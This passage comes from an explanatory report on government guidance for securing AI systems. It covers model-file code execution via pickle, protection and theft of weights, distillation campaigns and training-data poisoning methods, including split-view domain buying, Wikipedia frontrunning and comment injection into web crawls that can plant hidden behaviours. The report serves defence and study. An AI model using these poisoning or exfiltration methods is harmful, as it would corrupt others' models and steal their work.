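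The agencies also ask for logs of inputs, outputs, errors and "intermediate states", with automatic alerts. Frequent or repetitive queries deserve attention because they may come from a program that is probing the model. Logging the intermediate states of a large model in full is hardly practical, though. Meta's Llama models of this size have 80 layers, and each layer passes on 8,192 numbers for every token, which is a word or part of a word. At two bytes per number, that makes

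80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 MB per token

so an answer of 500 tokens would add about 655 MB to the logs, while its text takes up about 2 kilobytes. The manufacturer will have to pick out a small part of this, and the agencies give no advice on which part.

An update changes the model's weights, so the old test results no longer apply. The manufacturer should repeat the full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security before deploying the new version, and should be able to return quickly to the last version that worked. Rolling back undoes a bad update or a tampered file, but it doesn't remove an intruder who still has a password or fix a hidden flaw that was already in the older version.

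Finally, the agencies want organisations to delete models and keys beyond recovery when a process that exposed them ends. They also recommend backups that nobody can alter, which are hard to delete. Encryption can help organisations follow both recommendations. If every stored copy is encrypted, the manufacturer can destroy the key and leave the unreadable files in place. The NSA and its partners listed this method, cryptographic erase, in their May 2025 data guidance as one way to clear drives before reuse. It fails if anyone kept a copy of the key or an unencrypted copy of the model.

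### Hostile code in model files

The inspection step matters because some model files can run an attacker's program, as the TensorFlow demonstration in the 2023 guidelines showed. The best-known example is pickle, long the default format for saving weights in PyTorch, a popular machine learning library. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that loading a pickle file can set off dangerous attacks.

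A pickle file contains steps for rebuilding saved data, and the Python programming language carries out those steps when someone loads the file. The steps can include function calls. A legitimate file uses these calls to rebuild tables of weights, but a malicious file can call the function that passes commands to the operating system, and the command might copy the manufacturer's drawings to an attacker's server. Testing the model's answers can't prevent this, because the command runs while the file is loading.

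Scanners check a model file for suspicious functions without loading it, and attackers try to evade them. In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs documented malicious models on Hugging Face that got past some scanners by using an unusual form of compression, according to the security firm 8kSec. PyTorch has become safer. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, it now loads only weights by default. In this mode, a file can call only functions on an approved list. If a user switches the mode off, a hostile file can again run any code.

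Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face designed and the agencies mention by name, removes the steps. The file starts with a header that lists each table of numbers with its shape and position, and the numbers follow. If the header lists a table of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers at two bytes each, the program reads exactly 134,217,728 bytes and has nothing to execute. PyTorch's *Safetensors* adds that a 100 MB limit on the header stops a malformed file from using up the computer's memory.

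An outside audit largely supported the safety claim. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, though parts of the format's specification were imprecise. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), the audit itself, warned that two programs might read the same file differently as a result. It also found that the tool for converting old PyTorch files could run hostile code, because it has to load a pickle file to convert it. The security company HiddenLayer identified Hugging Face's online conversion service as another weak point. The manufacturer should therefore do any conversion inside the isolated zone, or get the file in safetensors format from the start.

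The safetensors format also does nothing to secure the configuration files and Python code that often come with models. Unit 42 similarly notes that if a library for the newer formats reads a function name from a file's metadata and calls that function, a malicious file can again run code.

The safetensors format also does not check how a model's weights make it behave. An attacker who trains a model to give wrong advice whenever a certain part number appears can save it as a valid safetensors file. A code scanner will find nothing because the file contains no malicious code. The agencies recommend adversarial testing, which might catch such a model, but only if a tester happens to try something close to that part number.

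### Keeping the weights secret

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of making the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can also remove the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

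None of this applies once a developer has released a model for anyone to download because, as RAND pointed out, securing particular copies no longer has any value. The agencies did not draw this distinction, though it would save many organisations money. A company that runs an unmodified public model needs to stop people from altering its copy, but has no reason to keep it secret. If the company has trained the model further on its own documents, secrecy matters again because the new weights may contain traces of them.

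For weights that do need protecting, the agencies' first measure is to restrict access to a small group of privileged users under two-person control and two-person integrity. In practice, no one can reach the weights alone, and each person can notice if the other does something improper. A company can enforce this with mathematics as well as with a rota. Let k be the key that decrypts the weights. The company picks a random string a of the same length, computes

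b = k ⊕ a

where ⊕ compares the two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ, and then hands a to one administrator and b to the other. Either half alone reveals nothing about k, but together they give it back, since a ⊕ b = k. The weak spot is automation. Servers restart at three in the morning, and if the company lets a program fetch the key without waking two people, an intruder who takes over that program doesn't need two people either.

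The agencies also want organisations to "aggressively isolate weight storage", for example in a protected vault or a highly restricted zone, which is a separate part of the network with its own strict controls. They suggest switching off communication hardware that the storage doesn't need. They also want protection against side channels, which are clues such as power use or radio emissions that may let an attacker work out what a computer is processing.

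Stored weights should be encrypted, with the keys in a hardware security module (HSM). This is a tamper-resistant device that keeps keys and uses them without revealing them. But the agencies also list an HSM as a possible place to store the weights themselves. For a large language model that makes little sense, as the numbers for the manufacturer's model show. At two bytes per parameter, a common precision, the weights take up

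70,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 140,000,000,000 bytes = 140 GB

A 256-bit encryption key takes up 32 bytes, so the weights are more than four billion times larger. Storage space is the lesser difficulty. To produce one token, a model of the ordinary dense design uses all its weights, so writing a single answer at 20 tokens per second means reading

20 × 140 GB = 2,800 GB per second

AI chips have very fast memory for this purpose. A security module doesn't, and it can't run the model, so the weights would have to leave the module before the model could answer anything. The advice does suit small models. A spam filter with 50,000 four-byte weights needs only 200 kilobytes, and the agencies' definition of AI covers it too.

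The sensible arrangement is to keep the 140 GB of weights encrypted on ordinary storage in the restricted zone and put only the key in the module. When the server starts, the module checks that the request is legitimate and releases what the server needs to decrypt the weights into memory. A stolen disk or backup is then useless to the thief, but someone who controls the running server may still get everything, because the weights are readable in memory while the model works. Some newer AI chips can encrypt their memory traffic or shut out the server's administrators, an approach called confidential computing. The April 2024 document doesn't mention it, but the May 2025 guidance recommends protecting data during processing.

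The size of the file also helps the defender. RAND noted that the weights of the largest models run to terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. An intruder could send out the manufacturer's 140 GB in about 19 minutes at one gigabit per second, but would need 13 days at one megabit per second. The slower connection could still carry about 60 two-kilobyte text answers every second, probably more than the engineers need. A thief could cut the 13 days to a little over three by shrinking the model to four bits per parameter, usually with a modest loss of quality. A limit on outgoing data is still an inexpensive and useful control, which the agencies unfortunately left out.

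### Model inversion and model extraction

The agencies' remaining measure for protecting weights is to make APIs return only the data a task requires, "to inhibit model inversion". They did not define model inversion in April 2024, but their May 2025 data guidance defined it as studying a model's outputs to uncover details of its training data. On that definition, the measure protects the training data, although it appears under a heading about protecting weights. Copying a model through its answers is a different attack, called model extraction.

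The spam filter shows the difference. Suppose its developer set all the weights to zero before training. The training rule changes a word's weight only when the word occurs in an email, so a word that never occurred still has weight zero. An attacker sends the filter a message that contains only "Kestrel", the secret name of a company project. If the name never appeared in the training emails, the score is 0 and the filter returns

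p = 1 / (1 + e^0) = 0.5

If the filter returns 0.2 instead, the name was in the emails, mostly in ordinary ones. An attacker who learns this about the company's mail has carried out inversion. Extraction is copying the whole filter, one word per query as described earlier.

A filter that answers only "spam" or "not spam" makes both attacks harder, so the agencies' measure is sound even though their label is wrong. The confusion matters more when an organisation chooses its other defences. The May 2025 guidance recommends replacing personal details in the data with realistic substitutes. It also describes differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise to limit what anyone can learn about individual records but makes results somewhat less accurate. Both can help against inversion, but a competitor could still copy what the model does. Keeping the weights secret also helps protect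 the training data, because a thief with a private copy can query it indefinitely without anyone noticing.

Large language models are hard to protect by limiting outputs, because the output is what customers pay for. Developers can hide the probabilities behind each word but not the answer, so a competitor can still collect millions of answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. Lawfare treats the terms distillation attack and model extraction attack as synonyms, though distillation produces a model with different weights and some of the same abilities, and doesn't recover the original weights. Encryption, restricted zones and two-person control don't prevent distillation, because it doesn't require access to the file containing the weights.

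By 2026 distillation had become the best-documented way of copying leading models. According to the NSA's September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, six firms had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They reached the models through ordinary APIs, cloud companies, resellers and a grey market of proxy services that hide where requests come from.

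According to Anthropic figures reported by Lawfare, Chinese laboratories used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy honest customer could easily reach. A company following the April 2024 advice to watch for frequent or repetitive queries would miss many accounts like these if it looked at each one separately. The three American agencies behind the 2026 advisory therefore recommended comparing activity across AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers. They also suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could reduce the value of the stolen data, but an honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

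Hiding a model's reasoning is the closest thing to minimal output for a chatbot. The reasoning steps are valuable training material, and the advisory lists their extraction among the distillers' tactics. But hiding them depends on ordinary software working properly. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that the security company Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's process for compacting conversations that let researchers move reasoning traces between models, which could make distillation cheaper.

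The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was less worried about the long run, arguing that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He may be right about companies that depend on a constant supply of new answers, but the answers they have already collected remain useful to them even if detection improves.

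### RAND's security levels

Six weeks after the April 2024 document, RAND published a report with a five-level scale that ties security measures to the attackers they should withstand. The agencies had not offered such a scale. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at leading AI companies. It identified 38 ways to attack weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The right-hand column below gives an estimate of how far the agencies' controls would go if an organisation applied all of them well.

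| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Effect of the April 2024 controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Would stop nearly all |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Would stop most |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders | Would stop some; much depends on two-person control and on how few systems can read the weights |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations | Would slow them and might expose them |
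| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Unlikely to stop them |

The estimates drop at the upper levels because the agencies recommend little there beyond hardware protections "as feasible". RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what stronger protection would require. It extends the five levels to the research ideas behind AI models. For levels 4 and 5, it describes isolated facilities with shielding against emissions, government-standard vetting of staff and restrictions on researchers' travel. Some of these measures might be impossible without government help.

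RAND was writing about the companies that build the most advanced models and the agencies about organisations that run models built by others, so the comparison is a little unfair. But the agencies' advice is mainly for high-threat environments, and a maker of military aircraft parts has to expect attackers from RAND's levels 4 and 5. For that company the guidance is a starting point, and it lacks a scale like RAND's that would show how much more security the company needs.

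The AI companies may not be far ahead. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were between levels 2 and 3, with a few starting on level 4. This was a personal estimate, and the speaker acknowledged that the companies don't publish such information. Work on level 5, the top level, is still at the prototype stage. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a task force trying to turn it into a standard that companies could adopt.

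### Break-ins and insiders

The early leaks did not require a sophisticated attacker. RAND counted at least one permanent leak of a model that was among the best of its day, and possibly a second, citing incidents at Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta had given its model to approved researchers, and someone posted it online. An employee of a customer with early access leaked Mistral's model. That customer was in the same position as the aircraft parts manufacturer, and two-person control might well have prevented the leak.

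In a more recent case, Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered in early October 2026 that someone had used its internal credentials without permission. According to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), the company at first detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. About five weeks later, it disclosed that the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). The Taiwanese report specifies that the incomplete models included weights.

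In a second break-in on 24 October, the attackers went through an outside cloud provider to reach Fireworks' development machines, where they ran their own program. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators traced the first attack to a well-known criminal group that was after money. That is probably level 3 at most on RAND's scale.

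Encryption at rest does little to stop an attacker with valid credentials, because the system decrypts files for anyone it identifies as an authorised user. The relevant controls are phishing-resistant login checks, least privilege and isolation of the weights. Fireworks' repairs were similar; according to 林, it replaced credentials, removed unnecessary privileges and closed off network routes. The second attack also shows the danger of focusing on finished models. Unfinished models are stored on development machines, often under looser rules, and a half-trained model can still contain a customer's data.

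Many criminals want access to a model rather than its weights. They steal the access and resell it, a practice called LLMjacking. Greig cites Google investigators who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and as much as $1 million in total at some organisations before they cut off the access. Authentication keeps out people who scan the internet for unprotected models, but someone with a stolen access token looks like a customer. To stop that person, the organisation depends on alerts for sudden jumps in use and on being able to block a suspicious user at once, which the agencies also recommend.

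Insiders can steal valuable information other than model weights. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios. Two-person control over a weight file doesn't stop an engineer from copying design documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider research ideas harder to guard than weights because a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, but its staff know the ideas and can reveal them in conversation.

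## Keeping training data authentic

Vaults, encryption and two-person control protect a model's weights after training, but they don't fix a model that was trained on corrupted data. In the May 2025 document, the NSA and its partners therefore treat data as part of the attack surface, which is everything an attacker could use as a way in.

The spam filter's training rule, under which each email changes a word's weight by η(y − p)xᵢ, shows how much one false label can do. Suppose η is 0.1, and the filter already gives a spam message containing "lottery" twice a probability of 0.8. With the correct label, the weight of "lottery" changes by

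0.1 × (1 − 0.8) × 2 = +0.04

and with the false label "ordinary mail" it changes by

0.1 × (0 − 0.8) × 2 = −0.16

so one false label cancels about four correct ones. The attacker doesn't need access to the filter's code, its weights or the company's network, only to something the company will later collect. For example, people who click "not spam" supply new labels, and the agencies want organisations to guard such feedback as carefully as the original training data. They also warn that bad data can harm every model that someone later builds on the first one.

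### Ten practices, mostly about secrecy

The agencies recommend ten general practices, three of which concern authenticity: using reliable sources and recording where data came from, checking data with hashes, and signing every version. A fourth, using trusted infrastructure, helps protect both authenticity and secrecy. It combines zero trust with secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of a computer where data stays hidden and unaltered during processing.

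Another four practices keep data secret. An organisation should sort its data by sensitivity and restrict access accordingly, encrypt it, store it on certified devices, and use privacy techniques such as the masking and differential privacy described earlier. In general, a system's output should have the same classification as its input. If the aircraft parts manufacturer's model summarises a confidential drawing, the summary is confidential too. It is less clear how the rule applies when an engineer's question contains nothing confidential but the model answers with a detail from confidential drawings in its training data.

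The privacy techniques include federated learning, in which several organisations each train a model on their own data and share only the changes to the weights. The agencies warn that such methods can take a lot of computing power. They don't mention that federated learning makes poisoning harder to spot, because whoever runs the combined model can't inspect all the data.

The last two practices are secure deletion, for drives that an organisation wants to reuse or retire, and regular risk assessments.

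It is a little odd that more of the document's general practices deal with secrecy than with authenticity, since its main subjects are corrupted data and data drift. Secrecy does little to prevent poisoning, because an attacker can add false examples to a dataset without reading the rest of it, and much of the data at risk is already public.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

Suppose a company buys a file of 100,000 labelled emails to train its spam filter. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and keeps the result somewhere safe. Before training, it computes the hash again and compares the two. If someone has changed even one label, about half the bits will differ. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash.

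One hash for the whole file shows that something has changed but not what. A separate hash for each email shows which ones changed, but an attacker could delete some emails together with their hashes, and the remaining emails would still match theirs, so the company should also hash the complete list. No hash can reveal a label that was already false when the company computed the hash.

A digital signature also identifies who supplied the file. The supplier computes the file's hash and uses a private key to turn it into a signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. A certificate authority confirms that the public key belongs to the supplier. The agencies want the original data signed, and each later revision signed by the person who made it. They recommend signature methods that resist quantum computers, because someone with a quantum computer could one day forge most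 older kinds of signature.

A signature doesn't help if an attacker has copied the private key. It also stays valid as long as the key does, so an attacker may be able to replace the current dataset with last year's signed version unless the company also checks the date or version number.

A provenance record preserves the history. The agencies recommend a signed, append-only ledger, to which people can add entries but in which they cannot change old ones unnoticed. The usual way to build one is to include the previous entry's hash in each new hash:

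hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

where eₙ is the new entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". Suppose entry 1 records the purchase of the emails, entry 2 the removal of 2,000 duplicates, and entry 3 an employee's relabelling of 300 messages. Anyone who wants to hide the relabelling has to alter entry 3, which changes h₃ and every hash after it.

According to the agencies, such a ledger helps ensure that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". This is true only if someone else keeps a copy of the latest hash. Otherwise, whoever runs the ledger can alter an entry, recompute all the later hashes and present a consistent but false history. To prevent this, *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes entering the hashes of the training data in an append-only transparency log before training begins.

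The agencies also say that if a developer permanently crops or resizes an image, the new version should get its own entry. The company should check the database's certificate before each training run, and if the check fails, it should stop the run and audit the whole database. The agencies acknowledge that an append-only database makes deleting old data awkward. A company can mostly avoid this problem by storing the data elsewhere and recording only hashes and deletions in the database.

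| What goes wrong | Hash | Signature | Append-only record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file changes on its way to the company | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it if the record contains the file's hash |
| An attacker replaces a file and the hash published beside it | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it if the record contains the earlier hash |
| An authorised employee relabels emails and signs the result | Shows a change from the old version | Accepts the new version, under the employee's name | Shows who made the change and when |
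| The record's keeper rewrites its history | Misses it | Misses it if the keeper has the signing key | Detects it only if an outsider kept the latest hash |
| The data was false from the start | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The last row shows the most serious limit. If a supplier labels lottery spam as ordinary mail and then signs the file, the file passes every check. As with a signed model, the signature shows who supplied the file but not whether its contents are true. The agencies quote a similar warning about content credentials, which are signed details of a picture's or video's origin and edits. The warning is that credentials help people judge whether the content is authentic but don't establish that it is "true".

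### Split-view poisoning

Most training data for large models comes from the web, where content is generally not digitally signed. The agencies describe two attacks on web data and attribute the research to "various industry professionals", but their figures all come from one paper, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. In it, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could get false data into a dataset that someone else compiles. They worked at Google, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, the security company Robust Intelligence and the university ETH Zurich.

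Split-view poisoning works on datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content found there. LAION-5B, for example, consists of five billion web addresses of images, each with a caption. The images would take up several hundred terabytes, and copying them would raise copyright and privacy problems, so each user downloads them separately. By then, the owner of a website may have let its domain name expire. Anyone can buy the name and put a different image at the old address, so the user receives that image, with the original caption, instead of the one the compiler saw.

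The researchers looked up every domain in ten such datasets, from two locations, in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. Then they ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar, using prices from July 2023.

The agencies report that an attacker can often buy enough control of a dataset to poison it effectively for about $1,000, and sometimes for as little as $60. They don't say how much of the dataset that buys. According to Carlini and colleagues, $60 a year was often enough to control at least 0.01% of the images, or about 41,000 in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M, the agencies' example. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M (about 204,000 images) and at least 0.1% of COYO-700M (about 747,000). Older lists were generally easier to corrupt because more of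 their domains had expired. But COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to compile, and the domains hosting that 0.1% were already for sale on the day it was released.

These small shares can be enough to manipulate a model. In a test on their own copy of LAION-400M, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, all from domains that together cost no more than $1,000. A model trained on the altered copy misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. In another test, they got a safety filter to flag a chosen harmless picture as sexual content more than 90% of the time.

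The attack also depends on someone downloading the list after the domain changes hands. To find out whether anyone did, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains per dataset and logged the requests, without returning any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

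To fix this, the compiler can publish a hash of every image, and the user's download program can discard any image that doesn't match its hash. After the researchers alerted them, the compilers of six datasets added hashes, and the most popular download program gained an option to check them. Three datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

Hash checks stop this attack if the compiler computed the hashes before the attacker changed any images. But they also reject harmless changes. Websites often resize or recompress their pictures, which changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset called CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would throw out 62% of the surviving images, probably almost all of them harmless. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when a picture changes only slightly,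 would save many of these, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to evade them.

The agencies tell users to discard any data that fails the check but don't mention this drawback. They also want dataset compilers to download the data again periodically and look for changes. That helps, though a website can show the compiler the old picture and everyone else a new one.

### Frontrunning poisoning

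Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers undo most vandalism quickly. AI developers usually train on snapshots, which are complete copies that Wikipedia publishes twice a month at known times. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker makes an edit just before a snapshot. Volunteers may soon remove the edit from the live page, but the snapshot still contains it.

Carlini and colleagues estimated, without making any edits, that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia, though the agencies write that industry analysis "demonstrated" this. They used public records to work out when the process that copies Wikipedia into a snapshot had reached each article, and could usually predict this for the next snapshot to within about half an hour. They then used 18 months of edits to measure how quickly volunteers reverse changes, and found that about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. From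 these figures they calculated that 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the snapshot if the attacker tried once on every article.

English Wikipedia had about 6.5 million articles at the time, and copying them took nearly a day. An attacker who tried to edit them all would have to make roughly 75 edits per second, and Wikipedia would surely block the accounts. The researchers acknowledged that limits and bans would probably keep an attacker well below 6.5%, but the agencies omitted this caveat. The figure better describes the chance that one well-timed edit to an average article survives in the copy. That is still worrying if someone wants to change what models learn about a single company or politician, especially because they can try again. Many smaller editions are easier targets, and the estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

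Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, so that attackers can't tell when to strike. If reviewers take Δ hours on average to catch vandalism and the snapshot takes T hours, the share of articles protected is roughly

1 − Δ/T = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

for the average of 2.5 hours that the researchers measured. It could also hold each snapshot back while trusted editors remove bad changes. Volunteers undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would cut the surviving vandalism to a fifth.

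Both measures depend on someone noticing the bad edit. Less active articles and less widely spoken languages have few reviewers, and an attacker with several accounts can restore a deleted change. The agencies add that reviewers may accept subtle edits that look fine to people but affect what a machine learns. A company that just uses the data can't apply either measure. The agencies say it should use only snapshots "verified by a trusted party", but they don't name such a party.

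### Web crawls have no trusted original

Neither remedy works for a general web crawl, in which a program copies whatever pages it finds. No curator has approved an original version, so there is nothing trustworthy to hash, and nobody reviews changes. Crawls are also the main source of text for language models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public web archive, supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set, and all the documents in two others.

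Attackers don't even need to buy a domain, because many websites let visitors post comments. In a simulation, Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment would end up in training data. They detected comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. About 71.9% of their test comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages got through the filters that developers commonly use. Multiplying these gives

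0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13% of all crawled pages. This sounds small, but all of Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The danger shouldn't be overstated, though. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, poisoned comments did shift models' preferences between rival companies, but later training removed most of the effect in the larger models.

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. By late 2026, opponents of AI were running tools that feed false or useless text to crawlers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found 564 documents from three such sources in Common Crawl. One page, from a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated text, had also reached FineWeb, a widely used training set. These are tiny numbers, and Zhang and colleagues did not show that the text harmed any model,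 but its presence proves that these tools can get text into training data.

For crawled data, the agencies recommend checking that sources agree. A developer might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to corrupt all of them. Carlini and colleagues had suggested that developers "could" do this and left the details to future work. The agencies say developers "should" do it, but they also don't specify details such as how many sites are enough.

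The method rejects true information that only one site publishes, such as a small town's records or a manufacturer's own manual. It also accepts falsehoods that many sites repeat, and automated comments make it easy to repeat one. Elsewhere in the document, the agencies recommend removing duplicates, so developers would have to count the copies first.

The agencies say that organisations without the resources to check crawled data should not use it until "some sort of trust infrastructure" exists. This is sensible advice for a company building a dataset. But a company that buys a language model gets crawled data indirectly and can't inspect it, so it has to rely on the supplier's word.

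### What a certificate could prove

The agencies advise customers to "strongly consider requiring a formal certification" from suppliers of datasets and models that their products are free from known compromised data. They want compilers of web datasets to go further and certify, to the best of their ability, that the data contained nothing malicious or inaccurate when they published it. Later in the document, the agencies admit that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale data and call the task "a best-effort endeavor".

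The two positions are compatible only because the certificate covers just "known" poison, which makes it very weak. Certificates of this kind give suppliers a reason not to look for poison, because a supplier that finds a suspicious page has to clean the data, and perhaps retrain the model, before it can sign, while one that never looks can sign truthfully right away.

The compilers' certificate has the opposite problem, because nobody can check enough documents to know that it is true. Suppose a dataset has a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned. Earlier research that Graf and colleagues cite found that number sufficient to plant a hidden behaviour in a language model. If inspectors read a million documents chosen at random, the chance that they see none of the poisoned ones is

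(1 − 250/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.78

At one document a minute, one person would need about ten years to do the reading and would still probably find nothing. Automatic filters can check every document, but they often check for the wrong qualities. Zhang and colleagues found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of code samples from a data-poisoning service. A public filtering process for training code accepted 93.6% of them, compared with 95.0% of real code, because it checks form rather than correctness.

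The agencies' more modest suggestion is much better. They say suppliers should ideally describe their filtering and provide evidence that it works, such as test results. Customers can compare this evidence between suppliers, and suppliers can provide it honestly. A useful certificate would also list each dataset's exact version and hash, and commit the supplier to telling customers if it later learns that a dataset was poisoned.

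Customers currently have to trust the supplier even to check that list. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) build a system that could change this. During training, their software writes a signed, append-only record that commits to the data in every step and to compressed fingerprints of the weights before and after it. The system replays randomly chosen steps to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change. Outsiders can then check whether the developer used or left out a particular document. If researchers discover a poisoned page years later, a customer could find out whether the model was trained on it.

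The system made training at most 1.19 times slower for a model with two billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Liu and Sharma also assume that a dishonest developer can't forge the behaviour of the recording software. Proving that a document was left out requires access to the training data, and the system doesn't help with models that customers can reach only through an API, which include most of the leading ones. Even a perfect record would show only which data the developer used, not whether the data was true.

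### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

AI companies gave customers little information they could check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Some of the fall may come from new indicators and a different group of companies, but Wan and colleagues also found companies withholding facts they had published before. IBM scored 95, which shows that companies can disclose far more than the average.

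The European Union has required summaries of training content for new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. On 2 August 2026 the EU gained the power to fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). By early December, the tracker on the *GPAI Training Transparency* page of Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one.

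The summaries varied widely in quality. The AI Accountability Lab gave the French developer Pleias an A+ for both transparency and usefulness. It gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. These grades mainly reflect whether people such as copyright holders can use the summaries, since the official template covers data sources, copyright and illegal content but has no section on poisoning.

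The gaps still matter for security. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), most developers name well-known sources such as Common Crawl but not which version they used, and none lists the individual websites it crawled. Common Crawl releases a new version about once a month, so a customer who doesn't know the version can't tell whether the 564 documents that Zhang and colleagues found were in the archive the developer downloaded.

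California's AB 2013 requires disclosures about training data in 12 categories and extends to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune someone else's model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026). But Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) points out that high-level summaries are enough and that developers need not provide a searchable list of works. xAI asked a federal appeals court on 18 November 2026 to block enforcement against it, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November.

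Fuller lists of data sources would still leave out much of what a security team needs to know. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that disclosure can't make companies accountable while the practices and standards behind their systems stay hidden. For example, a developer can truthfully name Common Crawl as a source without revealing whether it tested its filters on a poisoned page.

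## Detecting poisoned data and data drift

Provenance checks can't reveal data that was false from the start, so the May 2025 document from the NSA and its partners also lists several remedies for poisoned data that may already be in a training set. Each remedy works only against certain attackers.

### Anomalies, duplicates and ensembles

Anomaly detection means finding training examples that differ statistically from the rest and removing them before training. Suppose the emails in a spam filter's training set have an average length of 200 words, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 80. A program can give each email a score

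z = (x − 200) / 80

where x is its length, and reject any email that scores above 3. An attacker who sends 1,000 words gets a score of 10, and the program removes the email. An attacker who sends 220 words gets 0.25 and passes. The method assumes that attackers can't or don't bother to imitate ordinary data. Real detectors measure many more properties, but OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of an online security guide that the agencies cite, warns that skilled attackers can still make their samples blend in. A strict detector may also throw out rare but valid examples, such as the few honest emails about lotteries.

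The agencies recommend sanitising data before every round of training by filtering, sampling and normalising it (putting it into a common form). Sanitisation prevents poisoning only if it destroys whatever makes the poison work. Graf and colleagues tested an extreme version, in which a language model rewrites the training text. Rewriting removed the effect of gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted claims favouring one company over another survived. A good paraphrase preserves the meaning of a text, so it also preserves the bias in claims like these.

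The agencies recommend removing duplicates and near-duplicates mainly because repeated data makes a model less accurate on new cases. Removing them works against poisoning only if the attacker repeats the same text. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, removing duplicate documents did not change how many planted comments survived, probably because the comments were on different web pages.

The agencies also suggest an ensemble, in which several distinct models vote on each answer. If an attacker has a 10% chance of fooling each of three models, independently of the others, the chance of fooling at least two is

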